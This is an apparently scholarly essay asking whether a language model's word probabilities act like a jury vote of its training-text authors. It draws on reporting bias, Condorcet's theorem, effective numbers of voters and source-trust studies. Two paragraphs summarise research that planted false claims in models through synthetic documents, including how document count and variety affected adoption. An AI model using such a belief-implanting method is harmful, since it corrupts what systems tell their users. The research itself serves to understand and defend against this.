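Frequencies in text are ambiguous even when every sentence is honest. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, discuss a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If people faithfully report every toss, "heads" makes up 60 per cent of the reports. If they instead predict the next toss, and each sensibly names the likelier side, all of the predictions are "heads". A corpus contains both reports, which are observations, and predictions, which are judgments in the theorem's sense. Wagner and Abend argue that a model's word probabilities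 match the probabilities of events only if the training text consists solely of faithful reports, in proportion to how often the events occur. They recommend asking a model to state a probability in its answer.

### Whether models inherit the bias

Colours offer a convenient test, because researchers can compare what people say about them when asked with what people write. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowd workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. These ratings are close to votes, since the workers were answering a question. The researchers also counted how often each colour word came directly before the name of the object in Google's collection of digitised books. "Green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers attached a colour to objects that have one typical colour,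 such as carrots, about 6 per cent of the time, and to objects that come in any colour, such as cars, about 20 per cent.

They then tested 14 language models of the time, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, on sentences such as "Most bananas are", followed by a colour. The models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the counts from books, where 1 is perfect agreement, and between 0.40 and 0.43 with people's ratings. The predictions were therefore closer to what people write than to what they say when asked, and Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone has an inherent limit.

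Results from larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that books mention most gives the right answer 44 per cent of the time. With five solved examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82 per cent and Google's PaLM reached 81 per cent. Across all the objects, PaLM's predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings and 0.60 with the book counts, the reverse of the order Paik and colleagues had found.

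Liu and colleagues suggest that the phrasing of a prompt may help a model recover the ordinary colour of bananas from text that often calls them green. Their prompt began "It is known that most", and people who write about what most bananas are like may well name the typical colour, even if "green banana" is the more common phrase. Writers also reveal beliefs that they do not state. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which shows that the speaker assumes people have two legs. A model can use such clues to correctly infer things that almost nobody writes down, and this inference depends little on how many people agree.

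The improvement is not universal. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concluded from earlier studies that models partly overcome reporting bias but still reflect biases in their training text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting bias persists in models that learn from images and their captions. People rarely mention what is absent from a photograph when they caption it, and only about 0.1 per cent of the two billion captions in the LAION collection use negation to describe the image. On a test that asks which attribute an object lacks, models trained on such captions scored between 11 and 16 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models and more data barely helped.

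Kamath and colleagues also had people write captions for 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2 per cent of the captions contained a negation. When the instructions asked for negations, 52 per cent did. People could see what was missing from the pictures, but they mentioned it mainly when asked.

These findings are compatible with the results on colour, because a text corpus contains much indirect evidence about bananas, while a caption that omits something may leave no trace of the omission. The strongest systems that Kamath and colleagues tested, which date from 2024, had nearly solved the questions about spatial position but scored at most 65 per cent on negation. Their developers do not publish the training data, so it is hard to say whether the systems improved because of their size or because of better-chosen data.

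### A simulated society of authors

Nobody can poll the people who wrote a real corpus, so Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, simulated them. This makes their experiment the most direct test of whether a model's beliefs follow the votes of those who wrote its training texts. Each simulated author had a ranking of some of 200 items, which Betz and Richardson illustrate with tennis players ordered by height. An author had an opinion about two players only if both were in its ranking. The texts, in a simple artificial language, were sequences of statements that one player is taller or shorter than another, some of which followed logically from earlier statements.

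Each society had 5, 15 or 25 authors, who shared a common ranking of none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players and otherwise had their own opinions. In half of the societies, authors could state any comparison they believed. In the other half, they could compare only players within about 50 places of each other in their ranking. This excluded more than half of the comparisons they might believe, although a reader could infer the excluded ones. There were five societies for each of the 24 combinations of these choices, or 120 in total. Each society's authors contributed equally to a corpus of 101,000 texts.

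Betz and Richardson trained a new model on each corpus, partly to fill in hidden words and partly to continue texts. To find the model's degree of belief that one player is taller than another, they hid the word for the relation and read off the probability the model gave to "taller". They compared this with what they call the vote ratio. For a statement s and n authors, it is

$$VR(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(s)$$

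where v_i(s) is 1 if author i believes s and can express it, 0 if the author believes the opposite and can express that, and 1/2 otherwise. If two authors out of five say "taller", one says "shorter" and two have no view they can express, the vote ratio is (2 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

The table shows the mean squared deviation between the models' beliefs and the vote ratios, as a range across societies of different sizes and types. The typical gap is the square root of this deviation, in percentage points.

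| Share of authors with a view they could express | Mean squared deviation | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117–0.197 | 34–44 points |
| Up to one third | 0.055–0.162 | 23–40 points |
| One third to two thirds | 0.038–0.122 | 19–35 points |
| More than two thirds | 0.010–0.024 | 10–15 points |

When most authors could express a view, the models' beliefs followed the vote fairly closely. They matched it best in the societies with restricted authors, probably because those authors had fewer different things to say and so repeated each one more often.

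The row for questions without votes is more surprising. The vote ratio there is exactly 0.5 by definition, so a typical gap of 34 to 44 points means the models often leaned heavily to one side, with beliefs near 0.9 or 0.1. This need not be an error, since restricted authors may all have held a view they could not state, and the model may have inferred it. A model can also combine one author's claim that A is taller than B with another's claim that B is taller than C to conclude that A is taller than C. But the players had no true heights in the simulation, so the experiment can't show whether such conclusions were correct.

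This is the best evidence for the wise-crowd argument that the frequency of a claim in text can stand in for a count of votes. Authors were not counted during training, yet the resulting beliefs were close to what one vote per author would have produced.

However, the design guarantees much of the result. Every simulated author was truthful, so a text contained only what its author believed. Each belief an author could express was equally likely to appear, which rules out reporting bias except for the limit on distant comparisons. All authors wrote the same amount, whereas the output of real authors is very unequal. Under these conditions, everyone with a view on a question has roughly the same author weight, and the frequency of a claim in the corpus is roughly its share of the vote. The experiment therefore confirms that training reproduces frequencies in the text. The simulation was built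 so that these frequencies would match the authors' judgments, but whether they do in human writing is disputed. Betz and Richardson say it remains open how far their results carry over to natural language.

The upper rows of the table are also the more realistic ones, because on almost any factual question, far fewer than a third of the people who wrote a real corpus have expressed a view. In the simulation, the models differed most from the vote when so few had expressed a view.

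### Consistent authors and inconsistent majorities

Suppose that the model did reproduce the vote on every question. Its answers could still contradict each other. Take three authors who rank Ann, Ben and Cleo by height, each without contradicting themselves:

| | Ann is taller than Ben | Ben is taller than Cleo | Ann is taller than Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author (Ann, Ben, Cleo) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
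| Second author (Cleo, Ann, Ben) | Yes | No | No |
| Third author (Ben, Cleo, Ann) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority holds that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cleo, but that Ann is not taller than Cleo. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. It can arise whenever a group votes separately on three or more statements that cannot all be true together, even though any two of them can.

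Betz and Richardson looked for such contradictions in their models. If two statements imply that a third is false, a model should not believe all three strongly. A model passes their test if its two lowest degrees of belief among the three add up to no more than 1. In the example, "Ann is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Ann" each have a vote ratio of 2/3, and 2/3 + 2/3 exceeds 1, so the vote ratios fail the test. Some of the trained models failed on as many as one in five of the triples tested. Models tended to fail more often when their authors' vote ratios did, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two failure rates.

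Betz and Richardson infer that the models are inconsistent because they aggregate judgments one sentence at a time, and say they see no other explanation. But the correlation is moderate, and there is at least one other explanation. More disagreement among a corpus's authors produces more contradictory majorities, and also makes the corpus harder to learn, which could make a model's answers erratic for reasons unrelated to aggregation. Both effects may well contribute.

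By the jury theorem, the majority of a large group of competent, independent voters is almost surely right on each question. Its verdicts would therefore hardly ever contradict each other, because contradictory statements cannot all be true. Betz and Richardson mention that XLM-RoBERTa, a model from 2019, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. These answers contradict each other, so they were not the verdicts of a nearly infallible jury.

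Training the models on texts they had generated themselves brought an improvement that more training on the original corpus did not match. In one group of societies with 15 authors, this self-training reduced the failure rate from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Betz and Richardson (2023) found a similar gain in a follow-up, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*. The models seem to have inferred consequences of their beliefs and revised the beliefs that did not fit. No author cast another vote, so any improvement came from reasoning over what the authors had already written. However, a model can also become consistent by settling on a false ranking.

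### Comparing models with surveys

If a model's probabilities were a record of votes, they should resemble the results of a survey that asked people the same questions. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) made this comparison in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, using 4,407 everyday statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". They recruited 2,046 people online, and each person said whether they agreed with 50 of the statements and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers asked 35 language models the same questions and treated the probability of "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, so a probability of 0.9 stood for 90 people in 100.

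They then scored how widely the population agreed about each statement. The correlation between the models' scores and the human scores was at most 0.43. The human scores were noisy too, since only about 23 people rated each statement, but their reliability was clearly higher, at 0.60. So the models' probabilities carry some information about how opinion divides, but they are a poor substitute for asking people.

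The models did somewhat better as individual respondents. Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. A model can therefore be reasonably good at giving the majority's answer but much worse at indicating how large the majority is.

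This comparison is limited evidence about the corpus. Many of the models had been post-trained, which changes how a model answers. The online workers were also a different group from the people who wrote the training text, so even a perfect record of those writers' votes might not match the survey.

The imaginary population based on Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 agreed overwhelmingly about figures of speech, while people agreed much more often about literal statements. This fits what Gordon and Van Durme would predict. Writers repeat proverbs but seldom state literal truths that everyone knows, so reporting bias could produce this pattern, though that is a guess about a single model.

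## One vote per person against weight by volume

Even if every sentence in a corpus were a sincere answer to the question it concerns, the authors would not be voting as Condorcet's jurors do. Each juror has one vote, but next-token training gives more weight to people who wrote more sentences. How much this matters depends on how unequal the authors' output is and on whether the people who write most also know most.

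### Why the theorem needs equal votes

The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 what is special about majority rule. In his setting, voters choose between two answers or abstain, and a voting rule turns their votes into a result, which may be a tie. He proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: if two voters swap their votes, the result stays the same.
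- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the opposite answer, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: a voter who moves towards an answer never makes it do worse, and breaks a tie in its favour.

Among people who have written about a question, weight by volume satisfies neutrality and positive responsiveness but not anonymity. In the Sydney example, three people had each written once that the capital of Australia was Canberra, and one had written eight times that it was Sydney. If that person swapped opinions with one of the others, opinion would still be three to one for Canberra, but the ideal predictor's probability for Canberra would rise from 3/11 to 10/11.

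May's conditions concern fairness, and his theorem does not assume that either answer is correct. The jury theorem, by contrast, relies on anonymity because its formula groups together all the outcomes in which k voters are right, which makes sense only if any k correct votes have the same effect. The proof that adds two voters at a time also assumes that the newcomers can overturn only a one-vote lead. If votes were weighted by volume, a prolific newcomer could overturn a lead of hundreds.

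### The effective number of voters

Something like the theorem survives when votes are unequal, but with a smaller number of voters. Let X_i be 1 if author i is right and 0 otherwise, and let w_i be the author's weight. If the authors are independent and all have competence p, the weighted share of correct votes has mean p and variance

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

With n equal votes, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The two variances match when n equals

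$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is the effective number of voters. It equals the actual number when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. If a single author has a share s of the total weight, the effective number cannot exceed 1/s², however many other people write. In the Sydney example, the four authors count as 11²/(8² + 3), or about 1.8, effective voters.

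In a larger case, 1,000 authors mention a question at the same rate, so their weights are proportional to their output. Ten of them write 9,900 tokens each and the other 990 write 100 each, so each group produces half of the text. The sum of the weights is 198,000 and the sum of their squares is 990 million, which gives about 40 effective voters.

If everyone's competence is 0.6, an equal vote among the 1,000 is wrong about once in ten billion times, while the weighted majority is right only about 89 per cent of the time. The 990 occasional authors nearly always favour the correct answer, by about 594 votes to 396, a lead of 198. Each prolific author counts as much as 99 occasional ones, so a margin of two for the wrong answer among the prolific authors cancels that lead. The correct answer therefore wins if at least five of the ten prolific authors are right (a probability of 83 per cent),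 and about half the time when exactly four are right (a probability of 11 per cent).

This loss matters less in a larger crowd. A million authors with the same split would amount to about 40,000 effective voters, and their weighted majority would be almost certainly right even at p = 0.51. More generally, if a fraction f of n authors write a share s of the text, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} \le \frac{n}{\dfrac{s^2}{f} + \dfrac{(1-s)^2}{1-f}}$$

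with equality when output is equal within each of the two groups. On Wikipedia and on social media, a small minority of users write most of the text. If the most active 10 per cent wrote 80 per cent of it, the effective number of voters would be at most 16 per cent of the number of users. If the most active 1 per cent wrote that much, it would be at most 1.6 per cent. For a question on which many thousands of people have written, either figure leaves a large jury.

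Inequality in output reduces the effective number of voters much more when it extends to the most prolific authors. Suppose that output is inversely proportional to rank, so that the second most prolific author writes half as much as the first, and the third writes a third as much. A million such authors amount to only about 126 effective voters, because the first author alone writes 7 per cent of the text. At p = 0.51, their weighted majority would be right less than 60 per cent of the time. A defender of the wise-crowd argument therefore needs to know how output is distributed among the authors as well as how many there are, and most web pages do not record enough about their authors for anyone to work out the distribution.

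*K2-V2* (2025), the documentation of an open language model, gives a median length of 330 words for its English web pages, with the longest at 100,000. In its Arabic collection, the median is 94 words and the longest document has 27 million, about 287,000 times the median.

A language model probably wrote more of that corpus than any other author. The developers had Mistral-7B-Instruct write questions and answers about a selection of web pages, and they added these to the end of each page. The original pages contain 695 billion words and the extended set about 950 billion, so the model seems to have contributed roughly 250 billion words, compared with 15 billion from Wikipedia in all its languages. The developers had another model check the answers on 8,000 pages, and it found over 95 per cent of them fully supported by the page. The additions therefore mostly repeat what the page's author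 had already written, which increases that author's weight without adding anyone's judgment.

### Repeated text

Ordinary web text is also repetitive. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) examined OpenWebText and C4, two widely used collections whose compilers had already removed duplicate documents. Each still contained millions of 400-character passages that occurred ten or more times, and some passages occurred tens of thousands of times. Quotations and advertisements are typical examples.

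Kandpal and colleagues generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often the models reproduced passages from their training data word for word. If models reproduced passages in proportion to their frequency, as the formula for author weights implies, a passage that occurs ten times in the training data would appear in the output ten times as often as one that occurs once. Instead, it appeared about 1,000 times as often. The pattern held across different model sizes, passage lengths and ways of sampling. A model trained on a more thoroughly deduplicated version of C4 copied about one-twentieth as much of its training data.

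The figure of 1,000 reflects how rarely the models reproduced passages that occur only once in the corpus. The models also produced repeated passages less often than those passages occur, but the shortfall was smaller, so a repeated passage had a much larger advantage over a rare one than its frequency would give it. The experiment measured only exact copying, though, and a fact that many people express in different words can influence a model's answers even if the model never reproduces any of their sentences.

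A test by Slocum and colleagues comes closer to measuring belief. They planted false claims in models by training them on machine-written documents of about 500 tokens each, and a model usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. They also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, so that the model saw each one more often. This made little difference for the more plausible claims, but variety mattered more for the least plausible ones. The model's endorsement rate for one of these fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. So a model may need many different texts before it adopts an unlikely claim, while fewer texts repeated more often can be enough for a likely one.

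### How developers reduce and restore repetition

Most developers now remove duplicates before training. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes removing exact and near duplicates across most of its datasets, except small ones that its developers had confirmed were high quality. They acknowledge an argument that such thorough removal also discards a lot of good text, but accept the loss because they have so much text.

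Deduplication makes weights more equal, but it does not give each person one vote. Suppose the developers in the Sydney example remove every post that exactly matches another. The eight Sydney posts shrink to one, and so do the three Canberra posts, which use the same words. The ideal predictor then gives each city a probability of 1/2. The procedure treats three people's agreement like one person's repetition, although a jury relies on agreement among separate people as evidence. Some methods remove only long repeated passages, and the version Kandpal and colleagues tested had a minimum of 50 tokens. Every copy of a seven-token sentence inside otherwise different posts would survive.

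After removing duplicates, K2-V2's developers put some of the repetition back by repeating documents three to ten times, depending on how many duplicates each one had. A page that thousands of sites had copied would count about ten times, instead of once or thousands of times. This seems a sensible compromise if copying is a sign of quality, as it may be for a standard reference text, but people also copy advertisements and rumours.

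Quality filters change the weights again. K2-V2's best subset of English web pages keeps about 22 per cent of documents, selected with a trained filter and a score for features such as headings, lists and tables. The selected pages tend to be longer, so the filter gives more weight to people who write at length. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* removes only about 3 per cent of the English text, but other teams had already filtered the collections that text comes from. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting a weight for each source and showing the model "verified, high-value data" more often.

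Some developers also train on their preferred text in a separate, later stage. *Olmo 3* describes training on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, followed by 100 billion tokens that combine the best of that material with mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. The second stage is less than 2 per cent of the size of the first, but it gives extra weight to authors whose text appears in both.

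These procedures are designed to give better text more influence, and the mathematics of voting offers some support for doing so. None is designed to produce equal votes, and their developers would probably see no reason to want them.

### When unequal votes are better

Equal votes are the best rule for equally competent voters. For independent voters of differing competence, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found the best rule in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate their result. If the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes, the rule with the fewest errors is a weighted majority in which voter i has the weight

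$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A "yes" from voter i is p_i/(1 − p_i) times as probable if "yes" is correct as if "no" is correct. Because the voters are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The rule chooses the answer with the larger total, which is the more probable answer given all the votes.

A voter with competence 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41, one with 0.8 gets 1.39, and one with 0.99 gets 4.60. Someone who is right exactly half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative one, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer. In the earlier example of an expert with p = 0.9 and two people with p = 0.6, the expert's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.81 between them, so the expert always prevails. The group is then right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent with equal votes. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025)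 makes the same point for two voters, where the best rule follows the better voter and is right exactly as often as that voter.

A defender of language models can use this result to make a strong reply. If, of the 1,000 authors, the ten prolific ones have competence 0.8 and the other 990 only 0.45, an equal vote is right less than 0.2 per cent of the time, because most of the voters are slightly more often wrong than right. A vote weighted by volume, which counts tokens instead of people, is right about 97 per cent of the time.

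The outcome depends heavily on the competences, as the following table shows for the same 1,000 authors.

| Competence of the ten prolific authors | Competence of the other 990 | One vote each | Weight by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Over 99.99% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 99.95% | 99.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | Under 0.2% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Over 99.99% | 8% |

In the second row, the prolific authors are far more competent than the others, yet equal votes still do slightly better. Many people who are each right 55 per cent of the time are collectively more reliable than ten who are each right 80 per cent of the time. Weight by volume has a clear advantage only in the third row, where the typical author is worse than chance.

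This makes the reply hard to combine with the claim that crowds are wise. In the third row, the ten prolific authors would be right 98 per cent of the time if they voted alone and tossed a coin to break ties, so the other 990 make the result slightly worse. The accuracy comes from ten experts who happen to write a lot. That may be a good reason to trust the answer, but it doesn't depend on how many people wrote the corpus.

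The best rule would make use of the other 990 by counting their votes against the answers they favour. Berend and Kontorovich prove that its probability of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where

$$\Phi = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac12\right)\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here Φ is about 14, so the best rule is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Weighting by volume cannot reproduce that rule, because the rule gives some people negative weights and a token count is never negative.

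### Whether volume tracks competence

With equal votes, the result in a large group depends on average competence. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group of independent voters is almost surely right if its members are competent on average, even if many of them are not. With unequal votes, the corresponding quantity is the weighted average, which one can write as

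$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,p)}{\bar w}$$

where p̄ and w̄ are the plain averages and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with more weight tend to be more competent. In the third row of the table, the plain average is 0.45 and the weighted average is 0.625. In the last row, the covariance is negative, and the weighted average falls to 0.4.

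People who write more may be either more or less likely to be right than people who write less. Journalists, scientists and people who write reference works produce a lot of text and usually check it, but marketing departments and people with a single obsession also produce a lot. The relationship can also vary by question, even among the same people. A doctor who writes constantly about medicine may also write a lot about economics while knowing less about it. So even if prolific writers are well informed in general, they may not be on a particular question.

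Even with a positive covariance, the weights can be far too unequal. The weight of a vote should grow with the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. This logarithm rises slowly, so someone who is right 99 per cent of the time should have only about 11 times the weight of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time. In the example, the ratio of weights is 99 to 1, which would be ideal if the occasional authors had competence 0.51 and the prolific ones 0.98. If the occasional authors had competence 0.55, the prolific ones would have to be wrong only about once in 400 million questions for that ratio to be ideal.

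Setting better weights requires some record of who has been right. Berend and Kontorovich consider voters whose competences are unknown, but who have each answered earlier questions whose correct answers are now known. Even then, no rule is best for every set of competences. For short records, they analyse a cautious rule that weights each voter by their observed rate of correct answers minus one half. This rule can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. Next-token training has no such record, because the loss compares each prediction with the token an author wrote, whether or not what they wrote was true.

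### Trust that a model learns from its corpus

A model might still learn from the text itself which sources to rely on. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* gives some evidence that this can happen. Krasheninnikov and his colleagues used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with invented ones. The model was also given definitions that each linked an invented name to a real person, and it absorbed more from those that carried the tag of a previously reliable source. The tags were random strings of six letters, so the model could have learned which was reliable only from its earlier training.

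The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different names and tags. It was stronger when the tags indicated reliability more dependably, and stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the definitions did not end with the real person's name. The exception came when the researchers asked the model directly whom an invented name stood for. It then did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this difference, which disappeared when they trained on all the data together.

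*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the main effect as inference to an explanation. If a source's claims keep fitting the rest of the model's training text, the source's reliability would explain the fit, so the model relies on that source for new claims.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar effect with styles that occur in real text. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographies for them, each in a different style. They trained Llama 2 on both sets in equal numbers, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. It favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 64 per cent of cases, the newspaper version over the social media version in 61 per cent, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 60 per cent. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.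 Within one family of models, the larger models favoured newspapers over social media more strongly.

These percentages count how often the model favoured one version, which can make a slight preference look large. On Krestnikov's mathematical problems, the model that scored only 59 per cent on his measure still favoured the correct solution over the planted error in 87 per cent of pairs. A preference of 64 per cent between two styles may therefore mean only a modest difference in weight.

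Li and colleagues also tested where such preferences come from. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and varied how often other, unattributed biographies supported each group. When both groups had equal support, the model had no preference. When one had more, the model favoured that group's claims even about people for whom there was no supporting text. Equal support also removed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels, and the preference reversed when nine in ten of the supporting biographies agreed with the novels.

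This suggests that models rely on formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. Whether agreement is a good sign of competence can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose that the rest of the corpus is right on a share m of questions and that a source is right with probability p, independently of the rest. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

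$$pm + (1-p)(1-m) = (1-m) + p(2m-1)$$

Where most text on a subject is accurate, better sources agree with it more often, so a model that relies on sources that agree with most of the text gives more weight to competent authors. Where most text repeats a mistake, the best sources agree with it least. The preferences that Li and colleagues measured carried over from facts about some people to facts about others, so a model could learn to trust a source on subjects where the corpus is accurate and still trust it on a subject where the corpus is wrong. That is probably the most favourable case for the view that learned weights improve on weighting by volume.

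Repetition can overwhelm these preferences, at least when the conflicting text is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or organisation, each with an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set two social media users against one government agency and varied how the majority appeared:

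| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One copy, with both users named as its source | 6.2 points |

A jury would treat the first and third rows alike, since two people support the claim in both, and would ignore the repetition in the second. The models responded almost entirely to the number of copies. With two copies, every model switched to the social media version. Prompting models to consider credibility and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not remove it. Further training of one small model, together with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by almost 80 per cent. These findings concern how models handle a prompt when they must answer immediately. A model that reasons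 first might detect that two tables have the same source.

In training, too, a source's apparent standing can matter very little. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent, and found no clear difference in how far the model adopted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some of their tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Making the documents consistent with each other and having them state the claim directly strengthened belief most. These results need not contradict those of Li and colleagues, who used equal numbers of documents in two styles to support opposite claims, so style was one of the few things that could affect which claim the model favored. In each of Slocum and colleagues' experiments, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so the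 credentials of their supposed authors could make little difference.

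## Yes-or-no questions and questions with many answers

Condorcet's jurors vote yes or no, but most questions people ask a language model have many possible answers. Even if everyone who wrote about the capital of Australia had written exactly one sincere sentence about it, the classical theorem would cover only a yes-or-no question such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"

### From majority to plurality

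The classical proof needs a question with only two answers, because all the wrong votes then go to the same answer. With eleven voters, six right votes win and five lose. When there are more than two answers, the result also depends on how the wrong votes are split. Four right votes out of eleven win if the other seven split three, two and two, but lose if all seven agree. The requirement that each voter be right more than half the time also stops making sense, since someone can know a lot about a question with ten possible answers and still be wrong more often than right.

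List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a version of the theorem for any number of options. It uses plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Voters choose independently, and every voter has the same probability p_j of choosing option j. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is more likely than any other to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as voters are added.

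The first conclusion follows from a swap. Take any count of the votes in which a wrong option j wins, and exchange its total with that of the correct option c. The correct option wins the new count, which is more probable than the old one by the factor

$$\left(\frac{p_c}{p_j}\right)^{n_j-n_c}$$

where n_j and n_c are the original totals. Every count that the wrong option wins therefore has a more probable counterpart that the correct option wins. The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, as in the classical case.

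Suppose 1,000 people choose among four options, and each picks the correct one with probability 0.3. If their errors are spread evenly, each person picks any given wrong option with probability of about 0.23, and the correct option wins more than 99 per cent of the time. If each person instead picks one popular wrong option with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.15 each, the correct option wins less than once in 10,000 times. The two cases differ only in how the errors are distributed.

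When there are k options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, a large group of independent voters tends to choose correctly if each voter's chance of being right is above 1/k. Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, derive the same threshold for computer classifiers under the same assumption. If errors are uneven, passing the threshold isn't enough. With four options, voters who are right with probability 0.3 are above 1/4, but the group still tends to choose wrongly if each voter is more likely than that to pick one particular wrong option.

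Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give a similar example with a model's repeated answers as the voters. Eight of 20 answers are correct, and the result is decided by a plurality vote among nine answers drawn at random from the 20. If the 12 wrong answers all agree, the vote is right 20.5 per cent of the time. If they all differ, it is right 97.8 per cent of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that splitting a group of wrong answers never makes the right answer less likely to win. Predicting how a crowd will do therefore requires knowing how its errors are distributed as well as how frequent they are.

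Some of List and Goodin's calculations show how quickly reliability grows. The first probability in each row belongs to the correct option.

| Probability of each option | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 66% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 27% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 51% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

The number of voters needed depends mostly on the gap between the correct option and its strongest rival. It grows roughly as (p_c + p_r)/(p_c − p_r)², where p_r is the rival's probability. In the third row, the gap is so small that 1,001 voters still fail to choose the correct option about half the time.

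Plurality is slightly less accurate than rules that use each voter's full ranking of the options. List and Goodin consider 51 voters who each have a 0.4 probability of choosing the correct option and a 0.3 probability of choosing each of two wrong ones. They calculate that plurality picks the correct option 67 per cent of the time, while the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, does so 76 per cent of the time. People who write about a question rarely say what their second choice would be, so a corpus mostly lacks the rankings these rules need.

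### Many wordings for one belief

List and Goodin assume that voters are given a set of options and that each voter picks one. A language model has no such set. At each step it ranks every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and any string of tokens is a possible answer, though many of these strings mean the same thing.

Suppose that 100 people each write one sentence beginning "Swallowed chewing gum". Forty repeat the myth that it "stays in your stomach for seven years". The other 60 write true sentences, but 15 write that it "passes through you", 15 that it "comes out in a few days", 15 that it "leaves your body undigested" and 15 that it "ends up in the toilet". Most of the sentences are true, but the most common one is false. A predictor that matches these frequencies gives "stays" a probability of 0.40 and each of the other four verbs 0.15. At a temperature near zero,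 it repeats the myth nearly every time. If it picks continuations in proportion to their probabilities, 60 per cent of its answers are true, which is no better than asking one of the writers at random.

In general, if a share s of the sentences is true and they divide equally among m wordings, the truth beats a single false slogan only when s/m is greater than 1 − s, or

$$s > \frac{m}{m+1}$$

With four wordings, more than 80 per cent of the writers have to be right.

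The outcome also depends on where the wordings diverge, because a model generates one token at a time. If all 60 true sentences continued with "passes" and differed only later, "passes" would have a probability of 0.60 and the true answer would be the most likely, even though the writers' opinions had not changed.

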